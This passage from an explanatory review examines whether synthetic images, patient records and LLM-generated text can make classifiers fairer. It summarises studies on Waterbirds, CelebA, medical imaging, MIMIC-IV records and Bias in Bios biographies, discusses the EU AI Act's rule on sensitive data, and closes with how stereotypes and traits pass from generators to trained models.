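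AIM-Fair left much more bias on a harder task, predicting whether someone looks young, with men and women as the groups. It raised worst-group accuracy from 42.0% to 54.9% and cut the equalized-odds gap from 52.0 points to 28.2.

### Training the generator on each group

Better prompts help only if the image generator follows them. Waterbirds, a test dataset of 4,795 pictures, has two classes, waterbirds and landbirds. Few of its waterbirds have land in the background, so a classifier can learn to identify the background instead of the bird. Generating pictures of waterbirds on land could correct this, but Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* that Stable Diffusion often draws water behind the bird even when the prompt asks for land. Adding those pictures to the training data would strengthen the association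 between waterbirds and water. An earlier method avoided this problem with more precise prompts, such as a flamingo on pavement, but writing them requires knowledge of the subject.

Basu and colleagues instead fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the real pictures of each group separately, in three ways:

- **LoRA** trains a small set of added parameters on pictures of the group and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.
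- **DreamBooth** teaches the model a new word that stands for what the pictures have in common. Its designers meant it for a single subject, such as one particular dog.
- **Clustered DreamBooth** first sorts a group's pictures into clusters that look alike, then trains a separate model on each cluster. This suits a group like blond men, who may share little except their hair colour.

The researchers generated 5,000 images per group with each method and kept the best 75%, judged by how well an image matched its label and how closely it resembled the group's real images. They first trained a classifier on these balanced images, then retrained only its last layer on the real images, because updating the whole network on that biased data could have brought the bias back.

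They also repeated the experiment with 99.9% of the real pictures fitting the bias. In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, that would leave about five pictures against it. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first with the original imbalance and then with the extreme one. Group-DRO uses no synthetic data and concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond hair | UTKFace, gender |
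|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 → 29.0 | 47.8 → 31.7 | 74.3 → 31.0 |
| Group-DRO | 91.4 → 23.5 | 88.9 → 27.2 | 81.6 → 30.5 |
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 74.6 → 69.9 | 76.4 → 77.1 | 62.0 → 67.8 |
| LoRA | 86.5 → 61.5 | 82.3 → 73.5 | 68.6 → 64.5 |
| DreamBooth | 89.3 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 78.8 | 57.9 → 66.9 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 → 84.2 | 84.1 → 81.8 | 76.0 → 60.5 |

With the original imbalance, Group-DRO beat every synthetic method on all three datasets, so there was no reason to generate images if worst-group accuracy was the only aim. With the extreme imbalance, its accuracy collapsed because it can only give more weight to a small group's real images, and hardly any were left. The synthetic methods lost much less accuracy because their generators can use what they learned from other images.

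At 99.9% imbalance, Basu and colleagues generated images of blond men by changing the prompt on the model they had trained on blond women. The images keep the look of the dataset, while the prompt determines the group. This worked for hair colour and for birds but not on UTKFace, where the groups combine gender with age. There, at 99.9%, all three fine-tuned generators did worse than unmodified Stable Diffusion, and many of the images meant to counter the bias were irrelevant or unlike the dataset. Even at the original imbalance, only Group-DRO and Clustered DreamBooth beat ordinary training on UTKFace. Plain DreamBooth scored 16 points below ordinary training, apparently because its images of girls covered a narrow range of ages and ethnicities.

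Average accuracy often fell as well. With the original imbalance, Clustered DreamBooth lowered it from 94.9% to 88.4% on CelebA and from 84.5% to 83.5% on UTKFace, but raised it from 88.0% to 90.2% on Waterbirds.

AIM-Fair trains the classifier on photographs first and then on synthetic images, while Basu and colleagues use the reverse order. Neither method mixes the two within a training stage, so learning to tell them apart doesn't help the classifier at either stage.

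### Medical images

A generated medical image has to show the disease as it appears in the group it represents. Psoriasis, for example, often looks greyish or violet on darker skin instead of salmon pink, so darkening a picture of a pale patient would give the wrong result. Yet fewer than 13% of the images in Fitzpatrick 17k, a widely used skin dataset, show the two darkest skin types. Li, Zhang and colleagues report both facts in *FairGen* (2026). Their generator draws more often on rare combinations of disease and group, and they tune it to doctors' preferences so that it keeps the signs of disease.

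The reported fairness gains were 95.9% for skin images, 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for brain scans, with each figure summarizing several fairness measures. In a blind comparison, experts chose whether a real or a generated image better matched the features of the disease. They picked the generated image in 85% of comparisons for skin and 55% for chest X-rays, but only 25% for brain scans. The brain scans were single slices, in which the signs of dementia are subtle. The 85% preference rate doesn't prove that the generated skin images are realistic, because an image can match a description of a disease better than most patients do.

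A model made fairer at one hospital may not be fairer at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that removing demographic shortcuts from a classifier narrowed the gaps between groups on data similar to its training data, but the improvement did not carry over to data from elsewhere.

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known early evidence that synthetic images could help under-represented groups, in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (*Nature Medicine*). They trained diffusion models on three kinds of medical image, generated equal numbers of images for each group without changing how common each disease was, and added these images to the real training data.

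- **Chest X-rays.** On images from a different source, average AUROC rose by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes fell by 44.6%. The gap between racial groups fell by 31.7% on images from the original source. The other source had no race labels.
- **Skin images.** The researchers cut the under-represented sex to at most 100 training images. On patients from Australia, synthetic images then improved the detection of high-risk conditions by 63.5% and narrowed the gap between the sexes 7.5-fold.
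- **Tissue samples.** With few labelled images from two of the three training hospitals, the accuracy gap between hospitals shrank by 20 percentage points. On an unseen hospital, with all the labels available, synthetic images combined with random colour changes raised accuracy by 48.5% over the baseline, but by only 3.2% over colour changes alone.

In the tissue result, a simple adjustment of colours accounted for most of the gain in the new hospital, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal. In the skin result, the diffusion model had already been trained on unlabelled images from the Australian population, so the conditions were new only to the classifier. The X-ray result is a cleaner test because its generator had no images from the new source. The skin result is also complicated by the fact that the sex that was rare in training was common in the Australian test set, which gave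 any improvement for that group more weight in the overall score. Ktena and colleagues also warn that a poor or biased generator could make disparities worse, for instance by always generating the same version of a disease for one group.

#### Later tests on X-rays

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 68,000 chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, using prompts that combined the radiologist's summary with the patient's age, race and sex. For each summary, they requested images for all eight combinations of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. They used other classifiers to check whether each image matched the requested age, race and sex, and made up to three more attempts at any that didn't.

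The check discarded 9.4% of the prompts, nearly all because of race. The final set of 565,154 images has about 156,000 each for White, Black and Hispanic patients but 98,000 for Asian patients, for whom there were only 2,452 real X-rays. The check may also favour exaggerated images. An existing classifier identified race correctly in 98% of the generated images, compared with 95% of real ones, which suggests that the synthetic groups differ from each other slightly more than real patients do.

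The researchers trained classifiers either on a mix of synthetic and real X-rays or on synthetic X-rays first and real ones second. On more than 137,000 X-rays from five institutions, mixing raised AUROC by an average of 2.7%, and training in sequence raised it by 6.5%. Training in sequence also narrowed the underdiagnosis gap by an average of 19.3%. This gap is the difference between the best-off and worst-off groups in how often the classifier reports "no finding" for a patient who has one.

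The other fairness results were less consistent. On X-rays from the original hospital, the AUROC gap between groups defined by sex and race stayed at 0.149. On PadChest, one of the outside datasets, the gap between groups defined by sex and age rose from 0.295 to 0.315, which is within the margin of error. The underdiagnosis gap on PadChest fell from 0.603 to 0.490, which is still very large. Classifiers trained only on synthetic X-rays had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps between groups defined by sex and age, but they were less accurate overall than the ones trained in sequence, so a developer would have to decide whether smaller gaps or overall accuracy matters more.

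#### The order of training, and the problem of reused patients

*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two orders with much less real data, on the task of recognising COVID-19 in slices from chest CT scans. Its 40,000 synthetic slices were spread evenly over the 20 combinations of sex, age band (five) and diagnosis. The table shows the average Matthews correlation coefficient across the ten groups defined by sex and age, and the coefficient for the worst group.

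| Training data | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.852 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.805 | 0.524 |

When real slices were scarce, mixing them with synthetic ones did worse than training on the full real set alone, while training on synthetic slices first and real ones second did far better for the worst group. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that because synthetic slices outnumber real ones 80 to 1 in the mixture, the real ones can't correct the generator's errors. In sequence, they suggest, the classifier learns what to look for from the synthetic slices, then adjusts its decisions in small steps using the real ones. The balance of the synthetic slices also mattered. Classifiers that first trained on synthetic slices with the original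 imbalance did worse on average than the one trained on real data alone, however many real slices followed.

The paper presents this as doing better with 1% of the real data, but doesn't count the 62,829 real slices that trained the generator. The researchers also appear to have tested the classifiers on those same slices. If so, the synthetic slices could have passed on information about the test patients, which would inflate the results of every classifier that used them. This would affect the comparison between mixing and training in sequence less, since both used the same generator. The balance by age is also doubtful, because separate classifiers that estimated the age band of the synthetic slices agreed with the prompt only 33 to 37% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

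The same paper proposes using synthetic images to measure bias. A hospital may have so few images of women over 80 that it can't tell whether a gap in a classifier's score is real or due to chance. For groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in a small real test set, estimates of the classifier's score from synthetic images were off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.183 for estimates from the real test set. For larger groups, the real test set was more accurate, with an average error of 0.070 compared with 0.178. But these errors were measured against a bigger set of real slices that overlapped heavily with the generator's training data. A generator trained without those patients' images might do worse, so these results are weak grounds for replacing real test data.

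#### A review of 160 studies

A systematic review in *JMIR AI* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) covered 160 studies of synthetic medical images. Adding synthetic images to real ones improved results modestly, with median gains of 4.3% in accuracy, 5.3% in recall and 4.0% in the area under the curve. For segmentation, where a model outlines a tumour or an organ, the median gain was only 1.2% in overlap with the correct outline. Models trained on synthetic images alone generally did worse than those trained on real ones, with a median loss of 10.2% in the same overlap measure.

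These figures measure overall performance rather than fairness, so a 4% gain in accuracy could come entirely from the largest group. About three quarters of the studies used generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that learns to produce output a second network can't distinguish from real data, so the results are weaker evidence about diffusion models. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez judged only 60 of the 160 studies to have a low risk of bias, which here means flaws in how researchers ran or reported a study.

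### Patient records and other tables

Generators of patient records produce table rows instead of images. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a row is realistic, and a change in who appears in the table is easy to miss.

In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 200 records from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital patients, and asked for new ones in batches of 100. Their prompt named race as the sensitive attribute and length of stay as the outcome, and described how the other columns related to them. They also told the model to match the distributions in the examples. In the real data, 18% of the patients were Black and 82% were White. In the synthetic data, 49% were Black and 51% were White.

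The prompt had specified something other than an even split, though a designer may want one. The extra records of Black patients are also based on very few real ones. If the 200 examples matched the database's proportions, about 36 described Black patients, and everything else in the extra records came from GPT-4o's own assumptions.

The researchers trained a classifier on the synthetic records to predict whether a patient would stay longer than four days, then tested it on real patients. The gap in positive predictions between Black and White patients fell from 0.065 to 0.001. Switching a patient's recorded race changed the prediction by an average of 0.025, down from 0.042. But AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.644, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A classifier that gave every patient the same prediction would score a perfect zero on both fairness measures, so some of the apparent gain in fairness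 may be because the classifier learned less about patients.

In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed that generators trained on hospital data often distort the shares of small groups. They measure this distortion as the logarithm of the ratio between a group's share of the synthetic data and its share of the real data. The formula for representation bias uses the same kind of ratio.

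The method adds synthetic records to every combination of gender, race and age with fewer than 150 patients, to bring it up to 150. The records have to pass two checks. The first discards those that fall outside the range of the real data. The second uses a simple classifier trained to distinguish real records from synthetic ones, and accepts a batch only if the classifier does poorly. This tests directly for the shortcut described above, although a stronger classifier might find differences that this one misses. The researchers then trained a new generator on the enlarged dataset and counted the subgroups whose share was close to the real one.

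| Generator | Well represented, before and after | Highly under-represented, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 31 → 44 | 25 → 12 |
| HealthGAN | 25 → 47 | 24 → 13 |
| CTGAN | 22 → 31 | 21 → 16 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 38 instead of 47 for HealthGAN.) All three generators improved, but many subgroups remained distorted. Even a successful generator only reproduces the hospital's population, in which 2.4% of patients are Asian, so a group too small for a classifier to learn about may still be too small. Salarian and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the generated data, so there is no evidence yet that better representation led to fairer predictions.

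Another generator, HealthGen, produces synthetic versions of the measurements that intensive care units record over time, including the gaps where nobody took a measurement. According to *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations*, it could generate patient groups with a different demographic make-up without losing quality, and this helped make later classifications fairer in some settings.

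#### Combining generators with fairness algorithms

A developer could also generate the records first and correct them afterwards. Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, tested five generators with four correction methods, including reweighting and deleting the sensitive column. The records were educational, not medical, and covered 395 pupils' mathematics results, 5,550 Open University students and 21,792 law students. They trained models on the corrected data and tested them on real students' records. Their fairness score is 1 minus the average of three gaps between groups, so 1 is ideal.

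They conclude that the corrections improve fairness more on synthetic data than on real data. Reweighting the law student records generated by CTGAN produced the largest gain, raising fairness by 21.5%, compared with 5.7% for the real records. However, the CTGAN records started from a much lower score, 0.75 against 0.87, and both sets reached roughly 0.91 or 0.92 after correction. Most of the gain therefore made up for fairness lost when the records were generated. On the Open University data, the reweighted CTGAN records scored slightly higher than the corrected real records, at about 0.98 against 0.96.

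Fairness fell in 9 of the 60 combinations of a synthetic dataset and a correction method, and 7 of those 9 involved the small dataset of mathematics pupils. Reweighting was the best correction method for CTGAN on the other two datasets, but on this one it lowered CTGAN's fairness by 3.5%.

DECAF, a generator designed to remove chosen causal links between a sensitive attribute and other variables, had the most consistent fairness scores, at 0.91 on all three datasets. But classifiers trained on its data were among the least useful. Their AUROC was 0.47 for the mathematics pupils, compared with 0.97 for real data, 0.51 compared with 0.62 for the Open University, and 0.71 compared with 0.84 for law students. DECAF did better in the FairTabGen experiment, where its records of hospital patients gave an AUROC of 0.816 and cut the gap in positive predictions to 0.012.

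### When EU law allows real sensitive data

Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) exceptionally allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that they can't detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", so whether they may use the sensitive data depends partly on how well synthetic data works. They must also secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, and record why other data would not have been enough.

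The special categories come from EU data protection law and include health, racial or ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A company checking its hiring tool for bias would therefore need this exception to use applicants' ethnic origin but not their sex, which ordinary data protection law still covers.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to this rule as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would move the rule to a new Article 4a, extend it to AI systems and models that are not high-risk, and replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary". It would keep the condition about synthetic data. Parliament and the member states can change a proposal before it becomes law, so the final wording may differ.

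Whether the condition is met depends on how "effectively" is interpreted. A provider could argue that synthetic records are not effective if they make a classifier much less accurate, as FairTabGen's did. That argument would be harder to make for a task like recognising smiles, where synthetic faces removed most of the gap with little loss of accuracy.

Using synthetic data can still involve processing sensitive data. Training a generator on patients' diagnoses and ethnic origin uses sensitive data, and so does fine-tuning a separate generator on each ethnic group. AIM-Fair comes closer to avoiding sensitive data because it needs no group labels for its training photographs, but Zhao and colleagues still had to test it on real photographs with known groups to show that it worked.

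## How the generator's stereotypes reach the trained model

Adding synthetic examples of a group can make a model less accurate about that group. Li and colleagues trained a language model on biographies it had written, and the model became worse at recognising the occupations of real women, even when most of the synthetic biographies were about women.

Stereotypes can pass from a generator to a target model in several ways, and a developer who prevents one may miss the others. If a prompt doesn't name a group, the generator's defaults determine who appears in the data. If the prompt names one, those defaults still shape how the text portrays each person, how much group members differ from each other, and what opinions they express. A model can sometimes also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it.

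### Who appears when the prompt names no group

*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examines whom language models describe by default. The researchers asked four models for profiles of US workers in 41 occupations. The prompt gave only the occupation, and the models filled in details such as name, gender, ethnicity and salary. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 1,000. The researchers then compared the profiles with official employment statistics.

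In the typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek and Mistral-medium had the same gender. The more common gender made up 99% of GPT-4's profiles and 89% of Gemini's. The researchers also measured variety by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of each gender. It is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone has the same gender. About 23% of US chefs are women, for example, which gives 0.78. The average across occupations was 0.66 for the real workforce, but only 0.45 for Gemini, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.15 for Mistral-medium.

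The models didn't always give an occupation its real majority gender. All four made most chefs women, and 85% of Gemini's software developers were women, compared with 20% of real ones. The majority gender was reversed in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and 20 of those 27 were mostly male occupations that the model made mostly female.

On average, the profiles also underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Gemini's profiles were about as racially varied overall as the real workforce, but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

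In reality, men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women across the occupations with enough data, but the median gap was zero in the profiles from three of the four models. Such profiles could be useful for training a model that recommends salaries, but not for studying pay discrimination.

These models are no longer the newest, and the researchers used only one prompt template. Still, the results show that if a developer simply asks for 1,000 more chefs, nearly all of them may be women, which would leave the group-label cell for male chefs almost as small as before.

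Generated patients can misrepresent who gets a disease. In an early test, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,000 short case descriptions for each of 18 diagnoses. For conditions that are about equally common in men and women, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it mostly described men. For diseases that affect some groups more, it exaggerated the difference. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but 97% of GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients were Black and 81% were Black women. Hispanic and Asian patients were generally too rare, except in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they were too common.

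*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* later found a similar pattern in heart disease. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of 15 conditions, by an average of 30%. However, women typically made up from 65% to more than 80% of the characters in the stories that Chen and colleagues collected from ten models. A developer therefore can't assume that a generator favours the same gender in every kind of text.

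Asking the generator to be fair does not reliably work. Zack and colleagues tried telling GPT-4 to avoid bias, and it then over-represented women and Black patients in every disease, however common it was in those groups. Telling it to consider how common the disease is in each group made little difference. It is safer to set the number of examples for each group in advance by naming the group in each prompt.

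### How the text portrays a group

Naming the group controls how many examples it gets, but the generator still has to supply every other detail about the person. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that much of this detail will reflect outsiders' views. Text on the web rarely states who wrote it, and when a phrase such as "a blind person" appears, the writer may well be sighted. A model trained on this text therefore learns how people talk about a group, which may differ from how its members talk about themselves.

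To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four language models answered from the perspective of each group, 100 times per question. The researchers then used six measures to check whether each model's answers were closer to those of the group's own members or to those of people imagining them, which gave 24 comparisons per group for each question.

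One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border, a detail that would shape few people's views on immigration.

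The effect depended on the task. It was absent when the models judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote a sentence more positively, because the persona made little difference to these answers. Occupational biographies probably fall between these tasks and those that showed the effect, because most of the text is about the job but it can easily include clichés about the person.

The wording of the prompt can help. When it used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man", the generator's answers were often closer to those of real Black participants. Names were less helpful for White people, and no name indicates that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision.

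### Loss of variety within a group

Wang and colleagues also found that all four models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group and measure. When they sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. The models often described non-binary people as struggling to get others to use their pronouns correctly, as if they all had the same experience. The human participants were more varied; one, for example, used both "he" and "they".

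The researchers attribute the models' lack of variety to training that rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the usual loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so a perfectly trained model would reproduce the variety in its training text. Later training to make chat models helpful and harmless may narrow their answers further, which the researchers suggest as a reason the GPT models were especially uniform. But the answers of Wizard Vicuna Uncensored also varied less than people's, even though its developers had removed moralising replies from its training data.

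Synthetic examples that lack variety can harm a classifier even if each one is plausible. Suppose that 30% of real women surgeons operate on children, but 90% of those in a generator's biographies do. Balancing the earlier dataset of 1,000 surgeons means adding 708 synthetic biographies of women to the 146 real ones. The share of women surgeons in the dataset who operate on children then rises from 30% to about 80%. The classifier trains on as many women as men, but learns little about the women who do other kinds of surgery.

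Raising a model's temperature setting makes its choice of words more random. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 started to write nonsense, yet its answers still varied less than people's on every measure that took meaning into account.

More detailed prompts seem more promising. When the only aim was a wide range of answers, Wang and colleagues found that personas with at least five sentences of personal details, such as pets and favourite meals, worked better than demographic labels in three of the four models. The labels could also bring out clichés. GPT-4 opened some replies with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey" when answering as a Black woman, and used "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man. A developer who needs more examples of a particular group still has to name it, but can vary the other details independently. AIM-Fair's prompts varied details this way for faces, and the added variety greatly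 improved worst-group accuracy.

The four models date from 2023, so newer ones may do better, but there are signs that the problem persists. When Gadhia and colleagues tested OLMo 3, they found that later training added much less variety to stories about women than to stories about men.

### Training on the biographies

Most of this evidence concerns what generators produce, but Li and colleagues also trained models on generated text. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both generator and target model. They started with real biographies from Bias in Bios, 300 of men and 300 of women in each of six professions (architect, dentist, nurse, painter, professor and software engineer). They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 3,600 biographies in which 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% were synthetic.

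The researchers used a neutral prompt, which asked for a 100-word biography of someone such as a professor, and six prompts meant to introduce different forms of bias. They call a bias contextual if the prompt describes one person and contrastive if it compares two. A bias is explicit if the prompt states the group and implicit if only a name suggests it. An intersectional prompt combines several characteristics.

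| Form of bias | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | A biography of a female professor |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | A biography of a 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture |
| Contextual, implicit | A biography of someone called João |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | A man and a woman are professors at the same university; a biography of the outstanding one |
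| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same, with an age and a culture for each person |
| Contrastive, implicit | The same, with two names instead of two genders |

They tested each fine-tuned model on three tasks:

- **Biographies.** The model had to identify the profession in 1,800 real biographies, half of them about women.
- **Salaries.** It recommended a salary for each of 60 real biographies per profession, again half about women.
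- **Hiring.** It chose one of eight names, a man's and a woman's from each of four cultures (Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish). The prompt said that the candidates had similar qualifications. The researchers repeated this 60 times per profession.

In the biography task, every form and amount of synthetic data raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women. Contrastive prompts were more harmful than contextual ones, perhaps because asking for the outstanding colleague can lead the model to rank people by gender. Contrastive explicit prompts and contextual prompts with only a name had the worst effects. Using names therefore did not prevent harm here, although it brought GPT-4's answers closer to those of real Black participants in the study by Wang and colleagues.

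Except with the contrastive prompt with names, recommended salaries rose for both genders, but more for men, which widened the gap. Synthetic data meant to vary gender bias also changed how the model treated people from different cultures. In the hiring task, Spanish men gained more than Spanish women, while candidates with Arabic names fared worse than before under almost every condition.

#### Why more women's biographies didn't help

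With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture, yet accuracy fell for women and rose for men. Li and colleagues suggest that the imbalance in numbers helps explain the widening gap, but extra biographies of women should normally help a classifier recognise women's professions. The content of those biographies is a more likely cause.

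The theory of balancing also supports this explanation, since generator error can outweigh the benefit of equal numbers. If Llama's biographies of women professors don't resemble real ones, adding more of them trains the target model on more unrealistic text. Li and colleagues found that synthetic and real biographies had clearly different representations inside the model. But this explanation requires the difference to be greater for women, which they didn't measure.

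Some of the change could also come from losing real data, since a training set of 3,600 biographies that is 50% synthetic has only 1,800 real ones. Fine-tuning a model on just those 1,800 would have shown how much of the change came from that loss.

#### What the test says about careful augmentation

The researchers deliberately biased most of the synthetic data in this study to see what effect the bias would have. The real biographies already had equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so the synthetic ones had no imbalance to correct and could only leave the data as fair as before or make them less fair. The results may not apply to a developer who adds biographies of women surgeons to a dataset that has few of them, especially if someone checks the synthetic text first.

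Still, the results are relevant to ordinary augmentation. None of the prompts includes a request for a stereotype, and "a biography of a female professor" is roughly what a developer would request if a dataset had too few of them. That prompt also lowered accuracy for women. The study is therefore good evidence that naming a group isn't enough to make synthetic text safe, but weak evidence about augmentation that corrects a real shortage with filtered text.

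### The opposite result with GPT-4o-mini

A larger experiment by Li and colleagues moved decisions in women's favour. They took 89,600 real biographies from seven professions, with 6,400 men and 6,400 women in each, and replaced half with synthetic ones. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on this mixture, it recommended lower salaries for men and higher salaries for women. It also chose men less often and women more often in the hiring task, whichever form of bias the data contained.

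They conjecture that this results from alignment training, in which developers adjust a model to reflect values such as fairness and inclusiveness. If that training had already inclined GPT-4o-mini to favour historically disadvantaged groups, synthetic data that draw attention to gender could strengthen the inclination. The same kind of data would then push different models in different directions, depending on their existing tendencies.

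Alignment training is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has also had alignment training, so GPT-4o-mini's would have to be different or stronger. The two experiments also used different professions, and their amounts of data differed by a factor of about 25. To isolate the cause, researchers could take versions of one model from before and after alignment training and fine-tune both on the same biographies.

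Results from other models suggest that neither direction is universal. With 50% synthetic data, four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters followed Llama's pattern, with salaries rising more for men and the share of women hired falling. The salary gap generally widened with model size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has about as many parameters as the largest of the four, shifted in women's favour on both tasks.

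A shift towards women reduces a bias if the model used to recommend higher salaries for equally qualified men, but creates one if the model used to treat men and women equally. Li and colleagues treated the lower figures for men as a problem and tried to correct them.

### Opinions that people in the group don't hold

A generator can also be wrong about what people believe. Li and colleagues studied this with GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions and answers from many countries. In one question, respondents say how strongly they agree that making their parents proud has been one of their main goals in life. The researchers created synthetic answers by telling Llama to respond as a person influenced by Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture.

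Llama's answers differed considerably from those of real people, and more so for the Arabic and Chinese cultures than for the other two. Such errors are hard to notice because a synthetic example may be fluent and free of insults. Balancing the number of answers from each culture doesn't correct them, so a developer would have to compare the answers with real surveys.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 2,833 questions and tested it on 16 datasets in the four languages. With 10 or 20% synthetic data, it generally improved at tasks they consider only indirectly related to bias, such as detecting spam and offensive language. It got worse at tasks they consider directly related, such as detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults, and the decline grew with the amount of synthetic data.

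The two kinds of task are less distinct than these labels suggest. For example, a dataset of hate speech against women and immigrants counts as indirectly related, while one of insults counts as directly related. A developer who tested only the first kind of task could conclude that the synthetic data had helped.

The effects on stories also varied by culture. Li and colleagues had the model write stories about characters with names from each culture and measured what share of the adjectives were negative. That share fell for Spanish characters at every level of synthetic data, but rose noticeably for Arabic characters at the 20% and 50% levels.

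### Repeated rounds of training

Li and colleagues repeated the gender experiment over several rounds to see whether these effects build up. In each round they sampled 3,600 real biographies and mixed in 50% synthetic ones from the neutral prompt.

Recommended salaries kept rising for men and began to fall for women. The model chose Arabic candidates less and less often and Spanish candidates more and more often. In the biography task, accuracy eventually declined for men as well as women, so the early gain for men didn't last. New real biographies in every round were not enough to prevent this, at least at such a high share of synthetic data. (Other researchers have studied the longer-term process under the name of fairness collapse.)

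### A warning, a mask and a penalty

Li and colleagues tried three remedies, all of which leave the generator alone and change how the target model learns from its output. One puts a warning before each synthetic example to say that the text may contain bias. Another hides words that reveal the group, by masking names and cultures and replacing "he" or "she" with "they". The last adds a penalty to the training loss when synthetic examples differ from real ones:

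$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}[\phi(x,y)]\big)^2$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the model's internal representation of a question and its answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all examples of that kind. The penalty is zero when the two averages are equal.

| Remedy | Where it worked best | Where it did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Identifying professions; recommending salaries | Hiring, except slightly at 5% synthetic data; opinions and stories about cultures |
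| Masking | 5% synthetic data; contrastive prompts that state the group | High shares of synthetic data; bias that doesn't depend on particular words |
| Alignment loss | Salaries and hiring, especially at 5 to 20% synthetic data | Some forms of bias at 50%; survey answers that differ only subtly from real ones |

All three recovered some of the accuracy lost on women's biographies, but none worked in every case. The warning could backfire. With a small amount of data from the contrastive explicit prompt, it sometimes seemed to draw the model's attention to the contrast between men and women. Masking did worst on biographies, probably because it removes useful context along with gender. Like word swaps, it also misses clues to gender in the rest of the text.

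The formula compares only overall averages, so the alignment loss can miss differences between groups that cancel out. Suppose that on some feature, the real biographies of men and women both average 0, while the synthetic ones average +1 for women and −1 for men. With equal numbers of each, the synthetic average is 0 and so is the penalty, even though the synthetic data strongly separate men from women. Calculating the penalty for each group separately would detect this, but not a loss of variety, because a set of nearly identical biographies can have the same average as a varied one.

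With GPT-4o-mini, the aim was to raise men's salaries and the share of men hired. The warning raised salaries in almost all conditions, but it affected hiring only for the neutral prompt and the contextual prompts that stated the group. Masking raised both men's salaries and the share of men hired, though a gap between men and women remained. Li and colleagues conclude that changes during fine-tuning are not enough for subtle biases, and that developers also need to take care when generating the data.

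### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Checking the generated text may not catch everything. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that contain no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers.
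2. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without telling it anything about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes becomes much more likely to answer "cat". If social stereotypes spread in the same way, removing every stereotyped sentence from a synthetic dataset would not be enough.

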